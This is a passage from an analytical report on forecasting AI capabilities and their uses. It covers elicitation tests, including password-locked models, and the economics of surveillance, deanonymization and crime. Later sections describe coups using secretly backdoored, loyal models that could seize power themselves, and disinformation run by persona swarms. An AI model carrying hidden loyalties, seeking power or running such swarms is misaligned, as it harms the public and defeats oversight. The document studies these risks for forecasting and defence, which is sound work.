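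In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under half an hour (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure (2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). He still can't explain why about half the seeds that pass the known criteria never appeared in the standard.

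Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, and a computer can try every one as a starting time. The hard part was probably thinking of the right hypothesis, and the famous recollection may have kept people from looking elsewhere. The small number of starting times also counts against a backdoor. Even if the NSA had chosen freely among them and among the first 16 usable seeds for each, it would have had about 2³⁰ options, far fewer than the 2⁷⁰ assumed in the best-known theory of how it might have planted one.

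The case is weak evidence about models that the public can use, because the model was internal. A cheap way to get better evidence would be to give the problem to released models whose training data ends before October 2026, with and without the story about the joke. If they solved it only without the story, this would be a good example of a prompt hiding an ability.

The second surprise is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. About 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for similar oddities (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). Nobody knows yet what the new system does.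 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work, and that a Copenhagen team says it had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

That team had shared its unpublished work with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

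For forecasting, how the agents found the enzymes matters more than who found them first, which is a question of scientific credit. If the agents reached the result independently, they can do a kind of search that specialists consider worth years of work. But if scientists steered them towards a promising family of enzymes, the result shows much less about what agents could do for someone without that expertise. The full instructions and records of the agents' work would help to settle this, and a repeat of the search by people who don't know the answer would help more.

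### How to tell that elicitation was too weak

The first check is to read the failed attempts. A model that refused, used the wrong answer format, ran out of time or got an error from a broken tool may still have the ability. If many failures are like this, the score mostly measures the test setup.

The analyst should also check whether more effort still raises the score. Suppose the historian's model dates 20% of damaged charters correctly with a plain prompt. Adding a dictionary of medieval abbreviations raises this to 35%, and choosing the best of five attempts raises it to 45%. Since every addition has helped, 45% is unlikely to be the limit. If several different methods all stopped at about 45%, that would be better evidence of a limit, though a new technique could still exceed it. Having a second team build its own setup also helps, because a large gap between the teams' scores means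 that at least one of them did not get the model's best performance.

Fine-tuning is another check, because if a few dozen examples raise the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. The historian can give a much weaker model the same examples, and if it improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. Evaluators can also test their methods on a model with a known hidden ability. Jones and colleagues cite work on password-locked models, which developers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A team that can't recover the ability without the password should put little trust in its negative results on other models.

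Testing can't prove that a capability is absent, so the analyst should report the score along with the effort behind it, such as "45% after two people worked on the setup for two weeks, with five attempts per charter and no fine-tuning". For a dangerous capability, testers should put in at least as much effort as the people in the threat model could. A company that serves a model through its own interface can repeat the test when a better technique appears and restrict access if needed. A company that plans to publish the weights has to allow for techniques that people will invent after the release.

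## Deriving uses from falling costs and removed bottlenecks

Suppose testing has shown that a model can pick out the one important message among thousands of dull ones. To predict how people will use this capability, a forecaster can ask who would want the work done now that it costs so little. The forecaster can also look for activities that people can't complete because this part is too hard. Security researchers have used both approaches to study crime, and the same approaches work for harmless uses.

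### Breadth, depth and cheap judgement

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple model of crime for profit:

value = (profit per case × number of cases) − fixed cost

The fixed cost is what criminals spend before they reach the first victim, for example on finding a flaw in a popular program. The profit per case is what they take from a victim minus the cost of dealing with that victim. A legitimate business can do the same calculation for its customers.

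Attackers have usually had to choose between sending the same crude demand to everyone and spending weeks studying one rich target. The following table uses invented figures to show why they couldn't study everyone that closely.

| Approach | Taken from each victim | Cost of handling each victim | Victims | Fixed cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same demand to everyone | $1 | almost nothing | 100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
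| People study a few rich victims | $2,000 | $500 | 50 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
| People study everyone | $10 | $500 | 100,000 | $20,000 | −$49 million |
| A model studies everyone | $10 | $1 | 100,000 | $20,000 | $880,000 |

A tailored demand brings in ten times as much per ordinary victim as an untailored one, but the attacker loses a lot of money if a person has to do the tailoring. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* uses the cost of such effort to explain why most people escape harm online even when they neglect basic precautions. Effort spent on one victim is profitable only if that victim is worth much more than average, and fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Machines that can tailor demands cheaply remove this protection because the attacker no longer needs to be selective.

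Attackers also have to find worthwhile victims, which costs money. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) supposes that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else, and such signs are rare. If each attempt became a hundred times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000 attempts, and a sign five times as common among worthwhile victims would be enough.

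Attackers can also tolerate many failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a model's errors ruin 10% of attempts, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Some criminal uses may therefore appear before models are reliable enough for legitimate work.

### Finding the price at which reading pays

Carlini and colleagues compared a conventional program for detecting sensitive data with a language model on about half a million emails, public since 2002, from 150 employees of the American energy company Enron. The conventional program found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. The language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its flags were correct. Running the conventional program on the whole collection cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would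 pay off if a password was worth more than about 40 cents.

For most reading, however, the alternative to a language model is a person. Suppose pensioners' lawyers need to find every email in which a company's managers discussed a promise to its former staff. A person spending 30 seconds on each of 500,000 emails would take about 4,170 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $83,000, roughly a thousand times what the model costs.

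A forecaster can estimate how much a useful item must be worth to justify a search by dividing the cost of reading one item by the share of items that are useful. In this example, reading an email costs about 17 cents with a person and 0.016 cents with a model. If one email in 10,000 is useful, finding each useful email costs about $1,700 with people and $1.60 with a model. If each useful email is worth $100, the search would lose money with people but be profitable with a model. The most promising new uses are therefore likely to involve large collections in which valuable items are rare.

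Harder questions cost more to answer. Carlini and colleagues gave a model all of each employee's correspondence and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Only one of the models they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If the price were $3,000, or $20 per employee, and the information were worth only $1 per employee on average, the price would have to fall twentyfold to break even. That would take about 1.3 years if prices fell tenfold each year, and 2.7 years if they fell threefold.

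Forecasters should track the price of a fixed level of ability, since the newest model may cost as much as the last one. For example, GPT-4o mini was better at finding the Enron passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought the schemes they studied were probably still too expensive to be profitable. That November, Anthropic reported the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, which did not need to be profitable.

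By making judgement cheaper, language models can also open up services that were too expensive to provide. A lawyer's fee can exceed a small unpaid bill, so many small businesses write the money off. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes Garfield AI, a regulator-approved British firm that offers legal help with debt collection for about £2.

### Listening to everyone

The same calculation applies to mass surveillance. In another test, Carlini and colleagues had a model transcribe 680 recordings of Enron's phone calls and meetings and look for anything incriminating. The recordings lasted about 23 hours and cost at most $15 to process, or about 65 cents an hour. The model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company.

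In a city of a million people, calls might add up to ten minutes per person per day. At 65 cents an hour, a government could have a model listen to all of them for about $40 million a year. Human listeners at $20 an hour would cost about $1.2 billion, and the government would need about 21,000 of them every day. Using a model would also remove the risk that human listeners leak what they hear or warn a friend.

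Language has been another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into ten languages. The conventional program found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English, while the number the language model found varied by at most 6% between languages. A government that never had enough speakers of a minority's language could now monitor that minority as closely as everyone else.

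Reading everything with a language model can still be too expensive, even for a large technology company. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes an online platform where a language model labels about a million items a day, while users view items billions of times. The platform uses cheaper software to estimate the rest and checks that software against the model's labels. This limit is only weak reassurance about surveillance, because an agency could save money in a similar way, using a cheap filter on all messages and a good model on the few that look interesting.

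False alarms are harder to solve. Suppose 100 people in the city are organising a banned protest, and the system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. That would be 90 organisers and about 10,000 other people. Investigating each of them properly would overwhelm the police. But a second, more expensive model could reread the 10,000 files for very little money, and a government willing to punish innocent people could skip the investigation.

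Models can also help to build such systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable guidance for 33 of 55 direct requests on subjects such as monitoring software and methods for profiling individuals. Most of the requests didn't look malicious, and many would be normal from a company that installs security cameras. The result shows that expertise is easier to get, but not that any government has built a system this way.

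### Putting names to anonymous people

People who post under a pseudonym have mostly been safe because identifying them took a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this protection on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the identifying details from the users' profiles and gave the rest to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

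Lermen and colleagues stress that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is the cost. Older automated methods needed structured data such as film ratings. In a second test, with a pool of about 89,000 forum accounts, the new method matched 45% of LinkedIn profiles to the right account, with 99% of its guesses correct. The best older method matched 0.1%.

Location data give a similar result. Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, without the owners' names. Thees, Müller and Templ simulated such records around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers (*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, 2026). The researchers first searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 could be identified. Their agents correctly named 18 people and wrongly named one. Each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average.

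At that price, trying to identify the owner of every phone in a data set of 12 million would cost about $27 million. This estimate is rough because public directories might block so many searches. A study from 2007 identified only about 5% of its subjects from location data, but online maps and directories have improved since then, so language models are only part of the reason identification now works better. Thees and colleagues did not measure how long a person would take.

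Models can also reduce the one-time work of setting up a method. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) repeats a famous attack that identified Netflix customers from a few of their film ratings. With eight ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time, about the same as the original method, but without anyone having to adapt the attack to the data by hand. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with at most 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5.

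Success rates are much lower for people who have revealed less about themselves. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the participants in 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic had published without names. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that still seemed right after checking. Nobody knows the true number of correct matches, because the participants' identities are secret. The Hacker News users, by contrast, had all chosen to make their identities public, and Lermen and colleagues warn that such people are easier to find.

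A forecaster can estimate the cost of a correct identification by dividing the price of an attempt by the success rate. At $2 per attempt, a correct name costs about $3 if 67% of attempts succeed and about $59 if 3.4% do. Even $59 is small compared with the cost of many hours of an investigator's time, so a forecaster can expect people to attempt identifications in bulk even if most attempts fail. Failures can also harm bystanders. When Wen and Li's agents had the right name in their search results but chose someone else, they named a specific, innocent person 82% of the time.

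### Finding the step that holds an activity back

Cost calculations work best when a model can do the whole job. Many activities have several steps, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose an activity has five steps that must all succeed, four with a 90% chance of success and one with a 50% chance. The overall chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%.

| Change | Chance that all five steps succeed |
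|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Make one strong step perfect | 36% |
| Make all four strong steps perfect | 50% |
| Raise the weak step to 90% | 59% |

A modest new capability that makes an activity practical by removing its bottleneck can therefore change more than an impressive one that improves a step people could already do. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can retry a failed step.

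In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this method to cyberattacks. They argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the money, time or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot. They collect typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in them, and look for the bottlenecks in each. They then design tests of whether a model makes those bottlenecks easier to overcome, and combine the results into a score. They compare their collection of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, because it has to change as attackers' habits do.

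To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the working days and money needed to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks without AI. They called a phase a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the total. Preparing the tools took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks. Research on the target took 19%.

These shares limit how much a single capability can lower the cost of an attack. If a model made tool preparation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about one and a half times as many attacks. To make attacks ten times cheaper, models would have to help with almost every phase. The shares are rough, since only one or two experts estimated each attack from scratch. They also measure cost rather than difficulty, so a phase with a small share can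 still be the one that usually fails.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains how a developer can turn such an analysis into tests. Analysts start from a threat model, estimate the damage, choose a level of capability at which misuse becomes possible, and link that level to a score on a set of tasks. The developer then uses forecasts of when models will reach that score to work out how soon the safeguards must be ready.

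Wen and Li's work shows how measuring the steps separately can help find the bottleneck. Because the real interviews had no answer key, they also wrote 822 artificial ones based on people whose identities they knew. The best agents identified about 48% of these people. The right name appeared in at most 53% of an agent's searches, but when it did, the agents identified the person 91% of the time. For an agent that relies on search, perfect judgement would raise the success rate only to about 53%, while finding the right page 90% of the time would raise it to about 82%.

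This suggests that a better search engine could matter more than a smarter model, but search is not the only way to identify people. Two of the strongest models often seemed to have identified the person before they searched, and they could still identify most of those people without web access. Removing pages from the web may therefore not be enough to protect people. When there are two routes to the same result, the forecaster has to analyse both, because if one is blocked, people may use the other.

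Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. If millions of people can pursue a small debt for £2, the courts may become the next bottleneck. If a government can listen to every call, it may run short of officers to act on what it hears, at least until AI agents take over some of that work too. Planning is only one of the obstacles to a biological attack, so evidence that models help novices in the laboratory should change a forecast more than another improvement in their ability to plan one.

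### Demand, trust, detection and defence

Both methods can predict uses that never become common, because a task can be cheap and feasible without being worth anything. Herley gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need helpers, often unwitting ones, to pass the money on by a route that can't be reversed. Each helper is useful only once or twice, so stealing more passwords doesn't bring in much more money, and criminals sell stolen account details for a tiny fraction of the balance.

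An analysis that ends when the thief gets into the account would miss this. Such limits can also disappear for reasons unrelated to language models. Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin changed the economics of malicious software by making illegal payments easier.

Honest uses also depend on trust. Garfield AI needed regulators' approval, and the pensioners' lawyers would have to persuade a court that the model hadn't missed important emails. Checking a sample by hand would be enough for some purposes, but if someone had to check everything, the work would cost $83,000 again.

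Criminals and governments may not need anyone's trust, but they often need to avoid attention. Herley observes that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts competitors. Attacks that differ for every victim may be harder to recognise. A company that rents out a model can watch for suspicious requests, but two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's test used models with public weights, which can be run without such monitoring.

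Defenders respond as well, but their methods can make the text less useful or less accurate. Wen and Li tested automatic masking of names and places on a sample of 143 of the artificial interviews, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Replacing personal details with false ones cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it also made the interviews less useful for research. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests a method that rewrites the text with a language model. Human judges found false information in about 13% of the rewritten passages, and the method does not guarantee anonymity.

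Telling the models to protect privacy worked better on average, with a success rate of 22%. This is a weak defence because a determined attacker can leave the instruction out. Even when the models withheld the name, it had turned up in their searches 37% of the time.

Other defences work outside the model. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how much user data anyone can download. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. The forecaster should repeat the calculation with the most likely defence in place and check who would still find the use worthwhile. If a website's limits raised the cost of identifying a user from $3 to $300, most advertisers and fraudsters would probably give up. A cost of $90,000 to identify 300 dissidents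 is unlikely to stop a government.

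## Listing uses that nobody has made yet

Somebody had to think of searching a company's emails for secret affairs before anyone could work out what it would cost. People who list ideas without a method tend to repeat what they have read in the news, so forecasters use methods that help them find less obvious uses. Some have begun to use language models for part of this work.

### Crossing capabilities with people and places

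The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method that needs only pen and paper. A group writes a new development in the middle of the page and asks what it would lead to. They write the answers in a ring around it, then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. For example, if a model could hold a natural phone conversation for a few cents, clinics might phone every patient after an operation. Fraudsters might then pose as clinics, and clinics might respond by giving each patient a password. The wheel helps people find uses that exist only because of other uses, like the fraud and the password.

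Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, is more systematic. The analyst lists the options for each part of a problem and then considers every combination. For language models, the parts could be a capability, the person or group using it, and the setting.

| Capability | Actor | Setting | Candidate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a whole archive | Tenants' association | Housing court | Find every landlord who has wrongly kept deposits |
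| Reading a whole archive | Secret police | Church records | Find out who has sheltered dissidents |
| Holding thousands of conversations | Health ministry | Epidemic | Phone every patient daily |
| Holding thousands of conversations | Fraudsters | Epidemic | Pose as the health ministry |

Ten capabilities, 20 actors and 30 settings make 6,000 combinations, too many to consider one by one. But there are only 1,100 pairs (10 × 20 + 10 × 30 + 20 × 30), which an analyst can check for contradictions. If an actor could never obtain a capability, striking out that pair removes 30 combinations, one for each setting.

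The grid can only combine what somebody has put in it. An analyst who doesn't list "the company that trained the model" as an actor will miss the uses that only such a company could make.

### What language models add, and what they leave out

Filling in a large grid is tedious, so it suits a language model. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition, stating the domain, purpose, capability, operator and people affected for each. They gave the model 46 domains to cover, most of them from the EU's AI Act, because it would probably have listed the best-known uses otherwise.

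GPT-4 listed 138 uses of facial recognition and marked eight as unlikely. One of the eight was spotting plant diseases, which doesn't involve faces. Practitioners accepted the other 130 as realistic, but 91 of these already existed, leaving 39 new ones.

Herdel and colleagues compared the list with the titles and abstracts of 3 million papers to find uses that researchers had overlooked. Sixteen uses had no match, including identifying illegal loggers and checking the identity of voters. Most of the 16 are the same identity check in a new place, such as an embassy, an energy plant or a protected natural area. A grid that combines one technology with many settings will produce many such repeats.

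The evaluation consisted of nine studies with 25 practitioners in total. Seven were interviews with one person each, and two were online surveys. The practitioners said they rarely came across about half of the uses in their work. Compliance experts agreed with the model's legal risk rating for 94.5% of the uses. This figure is probably too high, because the experts saw the model's rating and reasoning before giving their own, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

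The list missed three of the 75 uses that the researchers had found in published papers. One was a pair of smart glasses that shows the name and social network activity of whoever the wearer is looking at, which could do more harm to privacy than most uses on the list. Herdel and colleagues also warn that a model's safeguards may stop it from suggesting risky uses. This is a serious flaw for a forecaster concerned with catastrophic harm, because the missing uses may be the ones that matter most.

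Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) automated the Futures Wheel in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They gave each of six copies of GPT-4.1 mini a one-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and had each copy work through three rounds separately. The wheels started from four products: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to end their lives with services that would help them.

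A run produced between 86 and 110 consequences on average, depending on the product. After the researchers removed the benefits and the duplicates, 27 to 47 distinct risks remained. They also had 84 people fill in the same kind of wheel, some with help from AI. Specialists without that help found 7 to 17 distinct risks per product. Other specialists judged 93% of the models' risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread across society, but they usually said this of no more than half of the risks people had found.

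The models' lists were broad partly because many entries were vague. One entry for the chatbot companion was a predicted national collapse of trust in mental health systems, with no explanation of who would cause it or how. Seven senior experts who reviewed lists for the other three products complained that some risks would apply to any AI system, and one noted that data breaches "happen all the time."

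These experts added 19 risks of their own, which were much more concrete than the models'. A child might tell the toy that someone is hurting them, and the message might never reach a teacher or the police. The suicide app could create a grey market in drugs, or a local government could use it to put pressure on vulnerable people. The models had produced no environmental risks, and at most one political risk for three of the four products. A list with so few political risks is unlikely to reveal that AI could help someone stage a coup.

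The models mostly left out particular people with particular motives. Fröhling and colleagues recommend starting from individual experiences and working up to effects on society. A forecaster looking for new uses could similarly give the model a person and a goal, such as a general who wants to stay in power or a nurse with forty patients, and ask what has stopped that person so far. People will probably still have to write the most dangerous entries themselves.

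The following five proposals came from people. In each, a model replaces someone whom others used to need, such as a soldier, a discreet mediator or an employee.

### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could allow a very small group to take over a country. Past attempts depended on soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse, desert or warn somebody. If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004% with 1,000 participants (0.99^1000) and 82% with 20.

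Preparation for a coup could start years earlier and look harmless. An army and a government might hand over planning, communications, logistics and some weapons to AI systems because the systems do the work better or more cheaply. People who might have refused to take part in a coup would then no longer hold the important posts. A head of state could openly make the systems loyal to one person by demanding that they obey every order from the top. Someone at the model's developer could do it secretly, by training the model to behave normally until a certain moment. If that model later helps to train its successors, it might make them loyal to the same person. A group with sole access to the strongest models could also use them to plan the takeover and break into its opponents' computers.

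This plan still lacks machines that can guard a parliament or hold prisoners, jobs that take large numbers of people. It also needs the armed forces to remove most of the officers a leader now has to go through to use the weapons, and the armed forces have strong reasons not to do that.

Another objection is that software can refuse orders too. If a developer trains a model to reject unlawful commands, every copy will tend to reject them, including copies that have replaced conscripts who might have obeyed out of fear. An automated army might therefore be harder to misuse than a human one, which is a good reason to insist on such training. But a plotter has to win over human officers one by one, and could convert every copy of a model at once with a single change to its weights or instructions.

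The plotter would also take a risk, because few people would be left to check whether the systems were loyal, and the systems might keep the power for themselves. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose control of the country to the systems.

No such coup was known to have happened by December 2026. The coup itself would come too late to serve as a warning, so forecasters have to look for preparations. One sign would be a government ordering a version of a model that no longer refuses unlawful commands. Another would be an armed force letting one official direct its AI systems without a record that courts or legislators can read. If the work is secret, outsiders may see neither sign, so independent auditors who test military models for hidden loyalties might be the only people who could give a warning.

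### Swarms of artificial personas

During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake Twitter accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that the content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some of the limits of such operations, in which people have to write, schedule and coordinate everything.

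"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work on several platforms. A human team could do this with a few invented people, but running ten thousand long-lived characters would have needed a very large and disciplined staff.

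An operator would first have the agents map communities and their members' beliefs. Each persona then joins a community and takes part in ordinary conversation, perhaps for months. When the campaign begins, the personas try different messages, measure the reactions and spread the versions that work. They also like and support one another's posts to make a view seem more popular than it is.

Small communities are especially easy to mislead in this way. Suppose 30 people in a town's online forum are arguing about a new power line, with 20 against it and 10 in favour. If 15 personas who have been chatting there about football for a year join in to support it, opinion appears to be 25 to 20 in favour. Residents would then misjudge what their neighbours think, even if they believed nothing false about the power line itself. The operator also avoids some of the difficulty that limited election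 deepfakes, because forum members already read and trust one another's posts.

Personas could also harass a journalist or politician, adapting to each reply, until the target withdraws from public life. They might also write for other language models to read. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. They believe it is meant for the programs that collect training data.

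Most of the technical components exist. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper about African democracies, concluded that memory, adaptive planning and consistent personas were already emerging, but that nobody had proved that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. An operator also needs thousands of accounts that survive platforms' checks long enough to earn trust, and these accounts may be harder to get than a capable model.

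The main doubt is whether a false majority changes what people do. Evidence that a model can persuade someone in a long conversation doesn't settle this, since a swarm works mostly through what bystanders see. People may also adapt by moving to private groups and relying more on established news outlets. Platforms have some reason to act, because users may leave if they can't find real people to talk to. But fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers, so Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to limit swarms only to a tolerable level.

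The start of this use will be hard to detect. Detection systems usually look for accounts that behave too much alike, but the accounts in a swarm vary their behaviour. Counting AI-written posts doesn't work either, because many unconnected people can also produce a large volume of political content with AI. Convincing evidence would probably have to come from an operator's or model provider's records. It would show thousands of accounts changing their approach in response to readers, over weeks, without a person telling them to.

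### Go-betweens that forget

Two research groups might suspect that they are working on the same problem, but not want to describe their projects to each other. A mutual friend could compare their plans, but would remember them afterwards. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model make the comparison instead.

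The groups first agree on a model, the exact question, the form of the inputs and the permitted answers, here only "yes" or "no". They then encrypt their plans and send them to a sealed computing environment. The model reads both plans, a separate program blocks anything except a permitted answer, and the environment erases the rest. Special hardware called a trusted execution environment can prevent the computer's owner from reading what happens inside and can produce a signed statement of which program ran.

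Cryptographers could already do this for precise questions. For example, two millionaires can find out who is richer without revealing how much money either has. But nobody can turn "Are these two projects competing?" into a fixed calculation, so cryptography couldn't help the research groups.

An inventor looking for money has a similar problem. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, and may not need to afterward. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into a sealed environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the environment deletes everything. The deletion is essential because, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains, owners who can read a log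 of the negotiation learn everything the agents told each other.

Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it. With no protection, the inventor reveals nothing and gets $4 million. In the sealed environment, the two agents split the additional $6 million equally, so the inventor gets $7 million and the investor gets $3 million. Since agents can make mistakes, the investor also sets a maximum price and the inventor sets a minimum.

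Secure hardware sometimes fails, so a secret can be too valuable to protect in this way. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing it among several providers, so that k of them would have to conspire to steal it. If each conspirator has a probability p of detection, and discovery costs each of them a penalty C, the most valuable secret that is safe is worth:

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

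If p is 50% and C is $10 million, one provider can protect a secret worth $10 million, and three can protect one worth $210 million. The calculation assumes that detections are independent and that somebody can collect the penalty, which is doubtful when the thief is a government.

Duddu and He (2026) describe a working prototype, completed by September 2026, in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. It ran models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on secure hardware from Intel and Nvidia. The hardware could not stop a cleverly worded question from making a model repeat or paraphrase what it had read, so they trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite any that revealed private information. They also made every answer take the same time to produce, so that response time would reveal nothing. They report negligible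 leakage and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on general tests. However, their "secrets" were mostly names and similar details in public texts, and they did not test attacks on the hardware.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on how a model behaves, whereas a cryptographic protocol comes with a mathematical proof. If the model's weights are public, both sides can inspect it, but a cheat can also test wordings on a private copy until one fools the model.

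Even the permitted answers can reveal too much. If the seller's lowest price is below a million dollars, a buyer can find it to the nearest dollar with 20 yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. The two sides therefore also have to limit the number of questions.

There is also no accepted institution to run such an environment or decide who pays when the model is wrong. If these problems can be solved, the environment could be useful well beyond business. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a regulator has a model inspect a company's code for badly protected personal data and learns only whether there is a violation. Rival governments might use the same arrangement to check each other's AI developers for a forbidden training run without exposing military secrets, although participants would also have the most to gain by cheating in this case.

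A contract between competitors that makes the model's answer binding would be evidence that people trust such a go-between, especially if the competitors sign another after the model has decided against one of them. A successful demonstration will not show that trust.

### Simulated populations

To learn how people would react to a pension reform, a government can survey a thousand of them about a few versions. This takes weeks, and newspapers may find out what the government is planning. A language model could simulate the public's answers instead. An analyst collects information about real people, writes a profile for each simulated person, has the model answer as each of them, and adds up the answers. The analyst can then secretly test thousands of versions overnight.

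Language models can imitate people surprisingly well when given detailed profiles of them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to answer a standard social survey as each person would. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

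Thin profiles are much less informative. When Fröhling and colleagues gave their simulated participants no attitude, over 90% of the consequences in the last round were negative. Assigning the six attitudes produced a more balanced mixture. This is reasonable for brainstorming, but the mixture would be misleading as a measure of public opinion because it mostly reflects which attitudes were assigned. The simulated participants also wrote about compliance costs and regulatory fragmentation, whereas members of the public wrote that people could die or lose their jobs.

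The method is probably most reliable for questions that resemble ones people have already answered, but governments often need to know about situations without a good precedent, such as a new disease or an unfamiliar kind of tax. People also influence one another. An analyst can model this by letting the simulated people talk among themselves, but then one wrong assumption can spread through the whole simulated population. The method still lacks a long public record of predictions made before the event and compared with what people did.

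Market research companies already sell answers from simulated customers without waiting for this record. Simulation will have reached public policy when a government cancels a survey or trial and adopts a measure because of a simulation. Harmful uses need less accuracy. A dictator might only want a rough idea of which arrests would set off protests, and the operator of a persona swarm could use a simulation to discard the weakest messages before showing the rest to real people.

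### Firms run wholly by agents

Someone could give an agent $10,000 and tell it to build a business. The agent would look for something customers would pay for, then start copies of itself to write the software, advertise it, answer complaints and keep the accounts. Another agent would compare the results and move money to whatever sold best. If one copy turned out to be an excellent salesperson, the firm could run a thousand copies of it the same day, which an ordinary company can't do with its best employee.

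Conventional software could already run a vending machine or carry out a trading strategy, but people had to decide what to do when something unexpected happened. Agents can now make many of these decisions, though not always well. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. People had to restock the shop, and it lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts.

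Models have improved a lot since then, but even the best fell short in Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI. Institutions are another obstacle, since many countries require a company to have a human director, and banks want to know who controls an account.

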